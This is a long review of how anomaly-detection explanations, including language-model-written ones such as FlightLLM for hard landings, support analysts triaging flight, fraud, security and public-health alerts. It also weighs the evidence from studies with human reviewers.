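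### How an expert's reason changes the model

Most review software records the analyst's decision. The model could also learn from that decision, and could learn faster if the analyst gave a reason. *Active Learning with Rationales for Identifying Operationally Significant Anomalies in Aviation* (Sharma, Das and colleagues, 2016) tested this on air traffic radar tracks from Denver, which contain position, altitude and the distance to other aircraft but no data from the cockpit.

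MKAD flagged 153 of about 2,400 arrivals in August 2014. Two experts reviewed all of them, settled their disagreements by looking at each other's answers, and judged 26 to be operationally significant. The review took about 33 hours, or 13 minutes per flag.

The researchers then tested whether a classifier could learn to pick out the significant flights from fewer reviews. In active learning, the software chooses which examples the expert labels:

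1. The classifier selects the unreviewed flag that is most likely to be significant.
2. An expert labels it and, if it is significant, gives a reason.
3. The reason becomes a new feature, which the software calculates for every flight.
4. The classifier retrains, and the cycle repeats.

Three reasons accounted for most of the flights that experts called significant: loss of separation, a large overshoot of the turn toward the runway, and an "unusual flight path". The researchers made loss of separation a yes-or-no feature, defined as another aircraft being within 3 miles horizontally and 1,000 feet vertically, unless it was on a parallel runway or in the same stream of traffic. They used a threshold for overshoot. For unusual flight paths, they averaged the tracks to each runway and measured how far each flight strayed from that average near the end. The experts' remarks about insignificant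 flights, such as "a little overshoot", were not useful as features because it is hard to say why something is not a problem.

The classifier judges a flight by its similarity to labeled examples. Overall similarity is a weighted average across features:

similarity = (w₁k₁ + w₂k₂ + …) / (w₁ + w₂ + …)

where k measures how alike two flights are on one feature. The researchers gave each of the 16 original features a weight of 1 and each reason a weight of 100.

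Suppose two flights match on 12 of the original features, with k equal to 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Their similarity is 12/16 = 0.75. An expert then labels the first flight significant because of a loss of separation, which the second flight did not have. Their similarity falls to 12/116 = 0.10, so the classifier will no longer treat the second flight as significant merely because it resembles the first in other ways. If both had lost separation, their similarity would have risen to 112/116 = 0.97.

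Sharma and colleagues measured what share of the classifier's top five and top ten flights were significant, and how many labels it needed to reach each level:

| Target | Labels needed without reasons | Labels needed with reasons |
|---|---|---|
| 80% of the top five | 32 | 8 |
| 90% of the top five | Not reached with 45 | 10 |
| 100% of the top five | Not reached with 45 | 29 |
| 70% of the top ten | 23 | 19 |
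| 75% of the top ten | 34 | 29 |

The experts' reasons cut the number of labels needed to reach the 80% target by three-quarters, but the reduction was much smaller for the top ten. Most of the improvement came within 35 labels, which would take less than 8 hours at 13 minutes each, instead of 33 hours. The experts typed their reasons into a spreadsheet, and the time estimate excludes the researchers' work of turning them into features. The team planned to replace this step with drop-down menus.

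These results are probably optimistic, because the researchers chose the weight of 100 after comparing four values on the same flights. They also tried the classifier on two other months. In July 2014, 16% of the reviewed flags were significant. Among the top five flags, 40% were significant with MKAD's ranking and about 46% with the new classifier. In July 2015, when 33% of the reviewed flags were significant, the share in the top five rose from 20% to about 30%. The paper correctly describes this as a 50% improvement, but picking five flags at random would have done slightly better. The share in the top ten rose from 20% to about 42%, which is better than chance.

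With all three reasons included, they carry 300 of the 316 units of weight, or 95%. The classifier is then close to a set of rules that experts have stated, much like an exceedance system. This makes it easier to explain, since software could show the experts' own words, such as "loss of separation", beside a flight. It also makes the classifier less likely to highly rank problems nobody has described yet, which anomaly detectors are meant to find.

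The danger depends on how an airline uses the classifier. Oza and Stephens describe putting one between the detector and the analyst to separate operational problems from false alarms. If the airline hides the supposed false alarms, nobody will correct the classifier when it is wrong about a new hazard. The airline would avoid this with little extra work if it used the classifier only to order the list and had analysts regularly review a few flags from the bottom.

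### Which flights to send for review

Memarzadeh and colleagues call their system SALAD, and it learns from class labels without reasons. It compares several ways of choosing the next flights to review. One is to choose those with the highest entropy, a measure of uncertainty:

H = −(y₁ log y₁ + y₂ log y₂ + …)

where each y is the predicted probability of one class. A flight with a 25% chance of belonging to each of four classes has an entropy of 1.39. One with a 97% chance of being nominal and 1% for each of the others has an entropy of 0.17. An expert's label for the uncertain flight will usually teach the model more.

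Another method, BALD, runs the classifier many times with random parts of the network switched off and chooses flights for which the runs give confident but conflicting predictions. The team's own method divides the flights into clusters, one for each known class and one for the uncertain flights between them. It starts by sampling only uncertain flights and gradually shifts to sampling all clusters equally.

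To test how quickly SALAD could discover new problems, the researchers started it with five nominal flights and five speed anomalies, but no examples of path anomalies or late flaps. Each round added labels for ten more flights. With BALD or the clustering method, accuracy reached 60% on every anomaly class within 130 to 180 labels. Random selection took 420 labels to reach that level for path anomalies and 460 for late flaps. BALD needed about half as many labels as clustering to reach higher accuracy on the two new classes, but it never reached 75% on speed anomalies, while clustering did after 310 labels.

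These tests simulated expert review by revealing labels the flights already had. SALAD therefore reached 75% accuracy after 200 labels with simulated reviewers who always gave the recorded answer. The pilots in Li's study agreed only weakly on whether flights were abnormal, so an airline would probably need more reviews, or two reviewers per flight as at Denver.

The "unknown" anomalies were also fairly common, at 7.2% and 3.2% of flights. A random batch of ten would contain a late-flaps flight about once every three or four rounds. In Oehling and Barry's data, the detector found 17 new safety-relevant cases in more than a million approaches. SALAD can learn a new class only after an expert has labeled an example, so for hazards that rare, the detector and the analyst still have to find the first one.

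## Can a language model write the explanation?

At Denver, the software learned from reasons that experts had written, whereas a language model writes the reasons for experts to read. A paragraph is easier to understand than a colored strip or a list of Shapley values, but it can mix recorded values with guesses about the crew and state both with equal confidence.

Xu and colleagues presented FlightLLM in August 2026 and believe it is the first system to use a language model to explain flight safety events.

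### From 30 seconds of data to a paragraph

FlightLLM explains hard landings by Airbus A320s in five steps:

1. Reduce the last 30 seconds before touchdown to about 40 features. Some have a plain physical meaning, such as the time from 20 feet to touchdown. Others are statistics that software selected, such as the variance of changes in vertical speed.
2. Turn each number into words by its percentile. The lowest 5% of values become "extremely low", the next 20% "slightly low", the middle half "normal", the next 20% "slightly high" and the top 5% "extremely high".
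3. Have CatBoost, the type of classifier used in the Doha study, predict whether the landing was hard. Give its prediction and probability to the language model as a hint.
4. Find the most similar normal landing and the most similar hard landing, and add both as examples.
5. Ask for a structured answer with a label, a reason and importance score for each abnormal feature, and a counterfactual, meaning a change that would have made the landing normal.

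The second step helps because language models often handle bare numbers badly. A vertical speed of −800 feet per minute could be routine or dangerous, and the label indicates which. But as with percentile bands, even an ordinary landing will have about four "extreme" values among 40 features, so the model always has something to write about.

The fourth step depends on how the features are scaled. FlightLLM measures similarity by the angle between two lists of features, and one feature, airspeed squared, is around 16,000. Without rescaling, airspeed squared would far outweigh a pitch rate of 2.8 degrees per second, and the "most similar" landing would be chosen mostly for its similar airspeed.

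The prompt instructs the model to rely only on the features it receives and to state when they conflict. It also instructs the model to relate abnormal features directly to "pilot operations and aerodynamics" and includes a dictionary that links features to pilot actions. If the answer then attributes the abnormality to the pilot's handling, that is partly because of the prompt.

### How often FlightLLM gets the landing right

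Xu and colleagues found 282 hard landings among 37,929 flights and added 422 normal ones, for a total of 704. The counts below are inferred from their published percentages, which fit a test set of 141 landings, 56 of them hard. Each of the last three rows shows the DeepSeek version with one step removed.

| Version | Accuracy | Hard landings found (of 56) | False alarms (of 85) |
|---|---|---|---|
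| FlightLLM with DeepSeek-V1 | 81.56% | 36 | 6 |
| FlightLLM with GPT-3.5 | 81.56% | 38 | 8 |
| FlightLLM with GLM-4.7-flash | 78.01% | 42 | 17 |
| SDTAN, the earlier attention model | 80.14% | 44 | 16 |
| Without the conversion to words | 76.60% | 45 | 22 |
| Without the CatBoost hint | 75.18% | 31 | 10 |
| Without the two examples | 73.76% | 46 | 27 |

The two best versions classified two more landings correctly than SDTAN did, but their recall was only 64% and 68%, compared with 79% for SDTAN. The researchers accept the lower recall because they want good diagnoses rather than an alarm. However, the DeepSeek version would have described 20 of the 56 hard landings to the analyst as normal.

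The low number of false alarms in the test also makes the warnings look more reliable than they would be in routine operations. Hard landings made up 40% of the test set but only about 0.7% of the original flights. At the same error rates, about 94% of the landings that the DeepSeek version called hard in routine operations would be normal.

The most important missing comparison is with CatBoost alone. The DeepSeek version got nine fewer answers right when CatBoost's hint was removed, so the language model clearly uses the hint. Without CatBoost's own score, nobody can tell whether the language model improves on the hint or mostly repeats it. If it mostly repeats it, the written reasons describe CatBoost's decision, even though the language model received CatBoost's answer but not how CatBoost reached it. SHAP values for CatBoost would then be the more faithful explanation.

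The choice of language models also limits what the test can show. GPT-3.5 dates from 2022 and DeepSeek's first model from 2023. GLM-4.7-flash is newer but small and built for speed. All three are far weaker than the leading models of December 2026, which can also write and run code to check a number. A current model might classify these landings better and make fewer errors in its text, but it still couldn't find the crew's reasons in a recording that doesn't contain them.

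### One hard landing, sentence by sentence

The researchers checked the text for one flight, which FlightLLM had classified correctly, by plotting the flight's traces against those of normal landings. They judged that the text matched the traces. Much of that match was inevitable, because the model had received features computed from the same traces and already labeled with words such as "extremely high".

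The output is more informative when each statement gets its own check:

| Statement in the output | Type | What the data support |
|---|---|---|
| The last 20 feet took 2.25 seconds | Restates data | The value is correct |
| The "maximum wind speed" was 12.18 knots | Misstates data | This was the crosswind, so the total wind may have been stronger |
| Pitch commands changed abruptly | Restates data | Their rate of change was in the top 5% |
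| The flare "might have been delayed or omitted" | Infers an action | The pitch trace shows a late flare, which rules out "omitted" |
| The pilot was "attempting to quickly raise the nose" | Infers an intention | The nose rose late and sharply, but no sensor records intentions |
| The pilot may have moved the stick "to maintain the glideslope" | Infers an action and an intention | The 32 recorded parameters include no glide slope signal |
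| The late flare caused a high descent rate at touchdown | Asserts a cause | The cited feature cannot establish this |

The causal statement rests on the 2.25 seconds, which is nearly the same measurement as the descent rate:

20 feet / 2.25 seconds ≈ 533 feet per minute

A short time from 20 feet therefore can't explain a high descent rate, just as flight path angle couldn't in the earlier causal study. The traces make a late flare plausible, but they also show that the aircraft was high in the last part of the approach, that the wind was fairly strong, and that the pitch commands fluctuated throughout. A gust, a late correction from too high a path, or poor technique could each produce a similar recording.

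Another sentence describes the aircraft's energy as extremely low and suggests "insufficient speed control or wind effects". The underlying feature is airspeed squared, and its value corresponds to about 127 knots. The 145-knot problem applies here too, because a light aircraft should fly slowly. FlightLLM also calculates the difference between actual and target speed, which would show whether the aircraft was too slow, but the output doesn't mention it.

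The model's explanation rightly included "might" or "may" in many of its inferences, along with the caveat that low energy alone doesn't necessarily lead to a hard landing. But the causal claim about the descent rate follows the hedged guess about the flare in the same sentence, so a busy reader could easily take both as findings.

### Advice from a counterfactual

According to the last part of the output, the landing could have been classified as normal if the last 20 feet had taken more than 3.5 seconds, the average descent rate from 50 feet had been below 400 feet per minute, and the pitch rate had stayed under 2 degrees per second. The output ends with advice that the pilot should flare earlier and "maintain consistent pitch attitude".

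This combines a prediction about the software with a claim about flying. An airline can test the prediction by changing the three features, updating the labels and the CatBoost hint to match, and running the model again in a fresh session. Xu and colleagues don't report running this test.

Research on similar tasks suggests that the test is necessary. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had seven language models make predictions from small tables of facts, such as a house's size and number of bedrooms. Each model then proposed changes to the facts that would reverse its own predictions, and the researchers ran it again on the changed facts. When there was no limit on the size of the changes, they worked 97% of the time on average on the income data, but many were too large to be informative. When OpenAI's o3 had to make a house expensive,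 it set every feature to its maximum in 46% of cases. When the researchers asked for the smallest change that would work, success on the income data fell to 36%.

Models that were stronger overall did no better in that study. However, in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) found that within a model family, each doubling in size raised the success rate on text tasks by about 12 percentage points. When they had the model name its key evidence before proposing a change, which is roughly the order FlightLLM uses, the changes more closely matched the evidence that people had marked but reversed the model's prediction less often, so an explanation can look more sensible to an expert while becoming less faithful.

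Even a successful rerun would validate only the prediction about the software. Taking 3.5 seconds over the last 20 feet means descending at 343 feet per minute, so the first condition amounts to "land more gently". Finding out whether an earlier flare would achieve that on this flight would take a simulator or an instructor, because flaring too early can make an aircraft float and land long. The advice about pitch is also odd, because a flare is a change in pitch attitude.

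### Three models that agree

Xu and colleagues also compared the importance that the three language models gave to each type of feature. All three put vertical speed, pitch and timing first. The researchers take this as evidence that the models captured the core mechanisms of hard landings.

A simpler explanation for the agreement is that the models received the same prompt, with the same labels, dictionary, examples and kind of hint. Any textbook would also list descent rate, pitch and flare timing as the main factors in a hard landing. The models could have agreed on these factors without learning anything specific about the flight.

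Agreement can also come from shared mistakes. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026), GPT-4.1 answered graduate-level science questions 50 times each. In 77% of these sets of 50 answers, at least 80% of the answers agreed, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those sets. Anthropic's Claude models also made some of the same errors more often than chance would explain.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when several models got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. With errors this similar, a majority vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. Using more accurate models may not solve the problem, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that they tend to make more similar errors.

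These studies used questions with known answers, but a hard landing often has no confirmed cause to check an explanation against. An airline can still test how much a model depends on its prompt by giving it the same landing twice, once with the hint "hard" and once with the hint "normal". If the model explains both labels equally fluently, its text depends more on the hint than on the flight.

### Reasons for drone faults, radio calls and airspace anomalies

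In *Towards Automated Air Traffic Safety Assessment Around Non-Towered Airports*, Darrell, Ghazanfari and colleagues (2026) gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro a radio transcript, weather report, flight tracks and chart from Half Moon Bay, a California airport without a control tower, where pilots announce their positions to one another by radio. One pilot turned toward the runway in front of an aircraft on a straight-in approach, and that aircraft's pilot warned that a go-around might be necessary. Gemini labeled this a right-of-way violation with a confidence of 0.91.

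The radio calls support the conflict. But Gemini also wrote that the first pilot was "misjudging the closure rate" of the other aircraft, and no input recorded such a misjudgment. The transcript attributes two calls to the approaching aircraft, one at six miles and 1,500 feet and another 33 seconds later at 10 miles and 3,300 feet. Those calls almost certainly came from two aircraft. The first pilot had announced a plan to turn after "the traffic on short final", which may have meant the nearer one. If so, the pilot may have overlooked the second aircraft rather than misjudged its speed, and would need different training. Checking the data for impossible positions would have exposed the problem with the transcript before the model wrote anything.

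The researchers also tested six language models on 94 artificial scenarios, using only radio calls and weather. In its best setup, GPT-5.4 missed none of the 63 dangerous scenarios but raised false alarms on 10 of the 31 normal ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed two and raised two false alarms. A much smaller open model, Qwen 2.5-7B, did slightly better than either overall. The researchers scored the labels but not the written reasons.

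Some systems use the same language model to detect an error and explain it. *SCOPE* (2026) describes one that monitors whether pilots correctly repeat air traffic control instructions. Its developers say that using one model for both tasks keeps the reasoning consistent. The system also suggests a correction based on the rules for radio wording and details extracted from the messages, so a person can check it against what was said.

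The airspace dashboard in *GURU* relies less on prose than on the category, confidence value and evidence trail it attaches to each anomaly. The developers treat the categories as suggestions for someone to review, not as findings that a violation occurred. The paper reports no accuracy for the categories and doesn't describe a language model writing the reasons. The developers think language models can help people review evidence but should not automate consequential safety decisions.

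A confidence value is only useful if the analyst knows what it measures. Gemini's 0.91 was the model's own estimate, with no record of how often such estimates are right. For satellites, GURU instead repeats each detection about 30 times with small simulated measurement errors and shows how often the result changes. An airline could do the same with a flagged flight to identify borderline flags, though a stable result can still be wrong.

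### Tying each sentence to a recorded value

Written accounts of time series contain many factual errors. Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Do Time-Series QA Systems Read the Time Series?*, audited two specialized models and found that the data supported only about half of their claims. The share of answers that passed each stricter test was lower still, except on consistency:

| Test of the whole answer | TimeOmni-1 | TimeOmni-VL |
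|---|---|---|
| The data support its factual premises | 2.1% | 11.2% |
| The reasoning follows from the premises | 27.3% | 34.3% |
| The conclusion matches the model's final answer | 64.0% | 92.2% |

In one case, the model correctly gave two amplitudes as 14 and 7.29 but then identified 7.29 as the larger. Its final answer matched this mistake, so a consistency check would have passed it. Both systems use fairly small models, and current ones may do better, but the results show why the facts, the reasoning and the conclusion each need a separate check.

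Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *TGTV*, built the first of these checks into a system for fixed-wing drones. Before the language model writes anything, other software assembles a package of numbered evidence:

- the anomaly score, its threshold and how long the score stayed above it
- the relationships between sensors
- the contribution of each of six time segments
- the five sensors that contributed most
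- the commands, attitude, speed and estimated wind

The language model must choose "fault", "normal" or "abstain", give a confidence value and cite the evidence for its reasons. The software then checks whether the citations and numbers match the package, and marks the answer invalid if they don't.

On a dataset of 46 labeled flights, the full system scored 0.944 on F1, a combined measure of precision and recall. Numerical rules without a language model scored 0.910, and a language model without the evidence requirements scored 0.794. Three specialists rated samples of the text from 1 to 5. The unconstrained model got 3.67 for readability and 2.33 for how well evidence supported its text, while the full system got 4.67 for both.

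However, a sentence with a valid citation can still be false. A model could cite the airspeed evidence correctly but wrongly blame the pilot for the speed. Wang and colleagues describe the evidence as associative and suggest combining it with maintenance records to find root causes.

For airline data, an explanation tool could check each sentence in this order:

1. **Find the source.** Require a parameter, a time interval and a group of baseline flights for every factual sentence. *TSVer* (2025) uses a similar sequence to check public claims against statistics, selecting the relevant series and then the dates before it reaches a verdict.
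2. **Recompute the value.** Ordinary code should do this from the recording, because a second language model could share the first one's mistakes.
3. **Compare the numbers.** *CaTS-Bench* (2025) allows a 5% error, but 5% of 140 knots is 7 knots, which is too much for an approach speed. Each parameter needs its own tolerance.
4. **Check the name, unit and direction.** This would catch the crosswind that FlightLLM called wind speed.
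5. **Reject statements with no recorded source.** This would remove the reference to the glide slope.
6. **Look for contrary evidence.** *TrajMind* (2026), which diagnoses slowdowns and bunching in traffic, runs several measurements for and against each diagnosis. It averages the support but keeps the strongest contradiction, so one clear counterexample can't disappear in an average.
7. **Separate inferences from facts.** Mark any statement about what the pilot did, intended or caused as a hypothesis, and list what could confirm it.

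An explanation can pass all these checks and still be too vague to help. For example, "The pilot should flare earlier" would fit many hard landings. *LineupRL* (2026) tests for vagueness by giving a reader a description and four sets of data, and asking which set the description matches. An airline could run the same test with an explanation and data from four hard landings.

After these checks, FlightLLM's paragraph might read: "The aircraft took 2.25 seconds to descend the last 20 feet. The nose came up later than on most normal landings, and the crosswind reached 12 knots. Possible explanations for the late flare include wind, a high approach and handling. The analyst could ask the crew and check the wind and the flight path before touchdown."

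A fixed template could produce most of that. A language model would be more useful for comparing the recording with material that a template can't process, such as the crew's safety report or notes from earlier reviews. The same rule can apply there, with each sentence linked to the passage it came from.

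## Do explanations improve triage decisions?

An explanation can be accurate and well written and still not help an analyst decide. The direct test is to have analysts triage some flags with explanations and comparable flags without them, then compare the decisions. No published study appears to have done this with flight data analysts. The four pilots in Li's study only rated how satisfied they were with different displays, and in the easyJet comparison nobody reviewed the flags without the tool's explanations.

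Researchers have tested explanations with people who handle alerts in other fields, mainly payment fraud and computer security. In the better-controlled tests, showing people which inputs drove a model's output did not make their decisions measurably more accurate, though it sometimes made people more confident. Studies of two recent systems report much faster reviews, but neither study isolates the effect of the explanations.

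### Students judging alerts with SHAP

In an early test, Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy (2019) asked 159 participants, mostly students, whether each alert from a classifier was correct (*A Human-Grounded Evaluation of SHAP for Alert Processing*).

In the first experiment, an alert meant the classifier predicted that a person earned more than $50,000 a year, based on five facts about that person. The 102 participants judged ten alerts twice, first with only the classifier's confidence score and then with SHAP values as well. They were right 59% of the time without SHAP and 61% with it. The difference could easily be due to chance, and a further test indicated that any real difference was smaller than five percentage points. In a separate round, SHAP made no meaningful difference to how much mental effort participants reported.

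This design probably made it hard for SHAP to help. People may stick to an answer they have just given, and they need little help finding the important fact among five.

The second experiment fixed the first problem and reduced the other. Its 57 participants judged whether school students would pass mathematics, based on 13 facts, and saw each alert only once. Each of two groups had SHAP for a different half of the alerts. Weerts and colleagues again found no significant effect, but this result is much less precise. SHAP could have halved the odds of a correct answer or more than doubled them. If participants were right 60% of the time without SHAP, they could have been right anywhere from about 42% to 80% of the time with it.

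SHAP did change what participants focused on. For one student, SHAP gave a large value to the number of absences. Of the 20 participants without SHAP, 2 mentioned absences in their reasons, compared with 11 of the 29 who had it. An explanation can therefore point people to a fact they would have overlooked, even if it doesn't measurably improve their decisions.

### Two studies of the same three fraud analysts

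Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021), in *How can I choose an explainer?*, tested professionals on their own work. Three fraud analysts reviewed real payments to an online retailer, all from the range of scores where the retailer's model was unsure. They worked through three stages:

1. 200 payments with only the transaction data
2. 200 payments with the model's fraud score added
3. 900 payments with the score and an explanation, 300 each from SHAP, LIME and TreeInterpreter, a method made for decision trees

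The analysts were right 62% of the time with the data alone, 51% with the model's score, and 57% to 60% with the score and an explanation. The score seemed to make their decisions worse. Explanations seemed to offset some of this harm, but the improvement over the score alone was not statistically significant, according to the paper's results section.

Three years later, Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, repeated the study with the same retailer and the same three analysts, using payments they had not seen before. The researchers describe the 2021 improvement as significant, which doesn't match the earlier paper. Their criticisms of its design are sound, though, and they made several changes:

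- Fraud made up 15% of the payments, as in the analysts' normal work, instead of 50%.
- Analysts could escalate a payment to a senior colleague, as they normally can.
- The main measure was money lost through mistakes, not the share of correct decisions.
- Each condition had 500 payments.
- Two extra conditions used fake explanations, one with randomly chosen features and one with irrelevant facts such as the last two digits of an internet address.

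Percent dollar regret, the money measure, divides the losses from mistakes by the revenue that perfect decisions would bring. The researchers estimated that a missed fraud costs the retailer three times the payment's value and a wrongly blocked sale costs 0.8 times its value. A legitimate sale is worth four times the payment's value to the retailer, because customers come back.

Suppose there are 100 payments of $100 each, 15 of them fraudulent. An analyst who approves everything is right 85% of the time, which is better than the analysts did in any condition of the study. But this analyst loses

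15 × $300 = $4,500

out of a possible 85 × $400 = $34,000, a regret of about 13%. With the model's score, the real analysts were right 82% of the time and had a regret of only 8.9%.

The table compares the two studies. The second column is a calculation that applies the 2021 error rates to a group of payments with 15% fraud.

| What analysts saw | Correct, 2021 (50% fraud) | 2021 error rates at 15% fraud | Correct, 2024 (15% fraud) | Dollar regret, 2024 | Average time, 2024 |
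|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 62% | 77% | 77% | 9.5% | 79 s |
| Data and score | 51% | 72% | 82% | 8.9% | 51 s |
| SHAP added | 60% | 79% | 82% | 9.7% | 67 s |
| TreeInterpreter added | 57% | 78% | 81% | 10.0% | 66 s |
| LIME added | 59% | 80% | 83% | 11.6% | 58 s |
| Random features added | – | – | 83% | 9.0% | 56 s |
| Irrelevant facts added | – | – | 81% | 9.7% | 62 s |

The calculation explains part of the disagreement. In 2021, analysts who saw only the data caught the most fraud, while those with explanations blocked fewer legitimate sales. Catching fraud counts for a lot when half of the payments are fraudulent. At 15%, avoiding false alarms matters more for accuracy, and all three explanation methods move slightly ahead of the data alone. (The calculation assumes that analysts would make the same errors at a different fraud rate, which they might not.)

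The mix of payments does not explain why the score hurt accuracy in 2021 and improved it in 2024. The 2021 result may be partly due to chance. It came from 200 payments per condition and had a p-value of 0.08, which Jesus and colleagues counted as significant because their threshold was 0.10.

The two studies' results on explanations are closer than they first appear. Neither study found that explanations significantly improved decisions compared with the score alone. In the 2024 study, real explanations also did no better than fake ones on accuracy or regret.

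The researchers added ten minutes for each escalated payment, so the times partly reflect how often analysts escalated. The score reduced escalations from 5.9% of payments to 2.2%, which accounts for about 22 of the 28 seconds it saved. SHAP then added 16 seconds, about 6 from extra escalations and 10 from longer reviews by the analysts.

Analysts said "I'm sure" over ten percentage points more often with real explanations than with the score alone. With fake explanations, they were about as confident as with the score alone, so they could apparently tell that something was wrong with the explanations. The analysts' decisions were about equally good either way.

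Both studies introduced their conditions in a fixed order, so practice and fatigue could have affected the comparisons. In the 2024 study, the first explanations the analysts saw were from SHAP and the last were fake. By the time they saw the fake ones, the analysts may have learned to ignore explanations that didn't help.

The 2024 paper also shows why a fair test needs a condition with the model's output but no explanation. In a 2018 trial, five anesthesiologists anticipated low blood oxygen better when they had a model's prediction with a SHAP explanation. But Amarasinghe and colleagues point out that the trial compared this with having no model, so the prediction alone may have produced the whole improvement.

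### Eight versions of SHAP and 3,735 reviews

Those studies may have used the wrong kind of SHAP. An attribution depends on what replaces an absent value, as it did with the two engines' fuel flows, and a better replacement might give a more useful explanation.

Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, tested eight choices. Their 37 participants completed 3,735 reviews across five datasets, including real card payments, health records and credit applications. Each participant saw cases with different versions of SHAP and cases with no explanation, on an otherwise identical screen. The researchers adjusted for case difficulty and each participant's experience.

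The results are odds ratios. A value of 1.5 for accuracy would mean that the odds of a correct decision were 50% higher with an explanation than without one. The odds ratios for clarity use the average explanation as the baseline instead.

| What replaces an absent value | Correct decision | Higher confidence | Rated clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 1.04 | 1.20 | 0.57 |
| The average | 1.05 | 1.49 | 1.17 |
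| Any value in the range, all equally likely | 0.84 | 1.02 | 0.79 |
| Values taken together from random past cases | 0.76 | 1.11 | 1.18 |
| A random past value for each feature separately | 1.19 | 1.20 | 1.52 |
| Values from cases that match the known features | 0.99 | 1.58 | 1.23 |
| Values that would change the model's answer | 1.02 | 1.55 | 1.25 |
| Values from cases with a chosen range of model scores | 0.79 | 1.30 | 0.68 |

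None of the eight reliably improved accuracy, and none shortened the typical review.

The claim in the paper's abstract that explanations "consistently" increased confidence is too strong. All eight odds ratios are above 1, but one is 1.02, which is practically no change. The results section names three versions that substantially raised confidence: the average, matching cases, and values that would change the model's answer. A fourth, at 1.30, is borderline judging by its published standard error. If participants would have called 30% of their decisions "strong" without an explanation, the largest odds ratio, 1.58, would raise that to about 40%.

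This is a problem for flight data, where parameters are closely related and matching cases are probably the most sensible replacement. In this study, matching cases raised confidence the most but did not change accuracy. The version that participants found clearest picks each value separately, so it is the most likely to produce impossible combinations.

The usual automatic tests of explanations were not useful guides either. Removal tests, for instance, did not predict which explanations people would find clear or which would make them confident. People tended to be less confident when explanations concentrated on a few features, although designers often assume that shorter explanations are better.

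The study is large, but it had nine conditions with only about 415 reviews each, so the accuracy results are imprecise. If participants were right 80% of the time without explanations, their accuracy with the most favorable version (1.19) could plausibly be anywhere from 77% to 87%. The results don't rule out an improvement of several points, which would be worth having.

Only five of the 37 participants were professional fraud analysts, and most reported no special knowledge of the data they were judging. The three fraud studies are also not fully independent, because researchers from Feedzai, which makes fraud-detection software, worked on all of them.

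### Disease data: 54 times as many events per minute

Delphi, a research group at Carnegie Mellon University, monitors up to five million public health data points a day for outbreaks and reporting errors. Its reviewers, like flight data analysts, must first decide whether an odd reading is real and then whether it matters.

Joshi, Gormley and colleagues (2025), in *An AI-Based Public Health Data Monitoring System*, describe three stages. Delphi first tried conventional alerts, which produced tens of thousands a day, and reviewers gave up on them and inspected the data by hand. The researchers then tried an algorithm that ranked unusual readings, shown as simple plots. Finally, they built a full system around the ranking, with these additions:

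- plots of the same measure in neighboring, larger and smaller regions
- a map and a panel showing where unusual readings were concentrated
- filters for data source, measure and place
- a history of how each reading's score had changed
- a standard form for recording the type and severity of an event

Over three months, reviewers recorded events 54 times as fast as they had by hand and 5 times as fast as with the ranking alone (6 times, according to the paper's conclusion). They also began to notice patterns across events, such as repeated jumps in respiratory illness in several Puerto Rico counties. They had recorded no such patterns by hand and only two with the ranking alone.

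The researchers registered their measures before the evaluation began and tested the system on live data, including outages, which few studies do. But the 54-fold increase does not measure the effect of explanations, because the ranking, screen and recording form all changed together. The slow method was hand inspection, although the abstract compares the system with "traditional alert-based methods". The ranking-only version is also a poor comparison, because reviewers never used it to document events for the people who rely on Delphi's data.

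Events per minute also measures speed, not whether decisions were correct. Reviewers made no later corrections to their records during the test, which is encouraging, but nobody checked all the events against an independent answer. With only three reviewers, one person's habits could strongly affect the results.

The system showed reviewers almost nothing about how the algorithm computed its scores. Most of the additions gave context, such as whether neighboring regions showed the same jump. For a flight analyst, the equivalent would be other landings on the same runway that morning. The result suggests that context can help, but measuring how much would require a controlled test.

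### Security alerts in eight seconds

Poinkar and Kazi (2026), in *An Explainable AI-Based Alert Triage Framework for Security Operations Centres*, report large gains from explanations in particular. They had 24 professional security analysts review 30 alerts in each of three conditions:

| What analysts saw | Average time per alert |
|---|---|
| The model's label | 47.3 s |
| The label and SHAP values | 15.4 s |
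| The label, SHAP values and a counterfactual | 8.2 s |

Adding the one-sentence counterfactual also raised accuracy by 7.3 percentage points over SHAP alone. If these results hold up, they are the strongest evidence that explanations help.

There is good reason to wait for a replication, because the paper doesn't report the order in which participants saw the conditions. If everyone started with labels alone and finished with the full explanation, practice would account for some of the speedup. In the study of eight SHAP versions, participants did review cases faster as they gained experience.

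The baseline is also unclear. The text gives 47.3 seconds as the time with the model's label, but a table gives about 47 seconds for analysts working without the tool. If the baseline is the time without the tool, the comparison mixes the effect of the explanations with the effect of the label.

The analysts may also have done worse than the software. The paper reports an F1 score of 97.9% for the classifier alone and 96.0% for analysts using the tool. It doesn't establish that both figures came from the same alerts, but if they did, the analysts would have scored higher by accepting every label. Eight seconds is little time to check an alert, so a study like this needs to record whether analysts looked at the evidence.

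Some of the supporting details are wrong. Poinkar and Kazi estimate that their tool would cut false positives from 17% to 5% of 5,000 daily alerts and save about 30 hours of work. But the 600 false positives this removes would take under 8 hours at 47 seconds each. They also compare their result with one by "Veerasamy et al.", but the reference leads to a paper on how companies adopt generative AI. These errors lower confidence in a result that is far more favorable than the others, though they don't prove that the timings are wrong.

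### What security analysts ask for

Rastogi, Dhanuka and colleagues (2025), in *Survey Perspective*, asked security professionals what they wanted from explanations. Most had not yet used tools with built-in explanations. They were most interested in confidence scores, links to known attackers or past incidents, and each feature's contribution. When they saw mock-ups of two screens, they preferred alerts with history and context, step-by-step instructions for responding, and charts rather than long text.

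The survey is weakened because some of its 236 responses were written by AI and submitted by people. Three researchers sorted the responses and kept those they judged to be written by humans, but the paper doesn't report how many remained.

Two of the requests overlap with what the fraud studies tested. The confidence score made fraud analysts faster in both studies, but its effect on accuracy was inconsistent. Feature contributions didn't measurably improve decisions, even though they made analysts more confident in the 2024 study.

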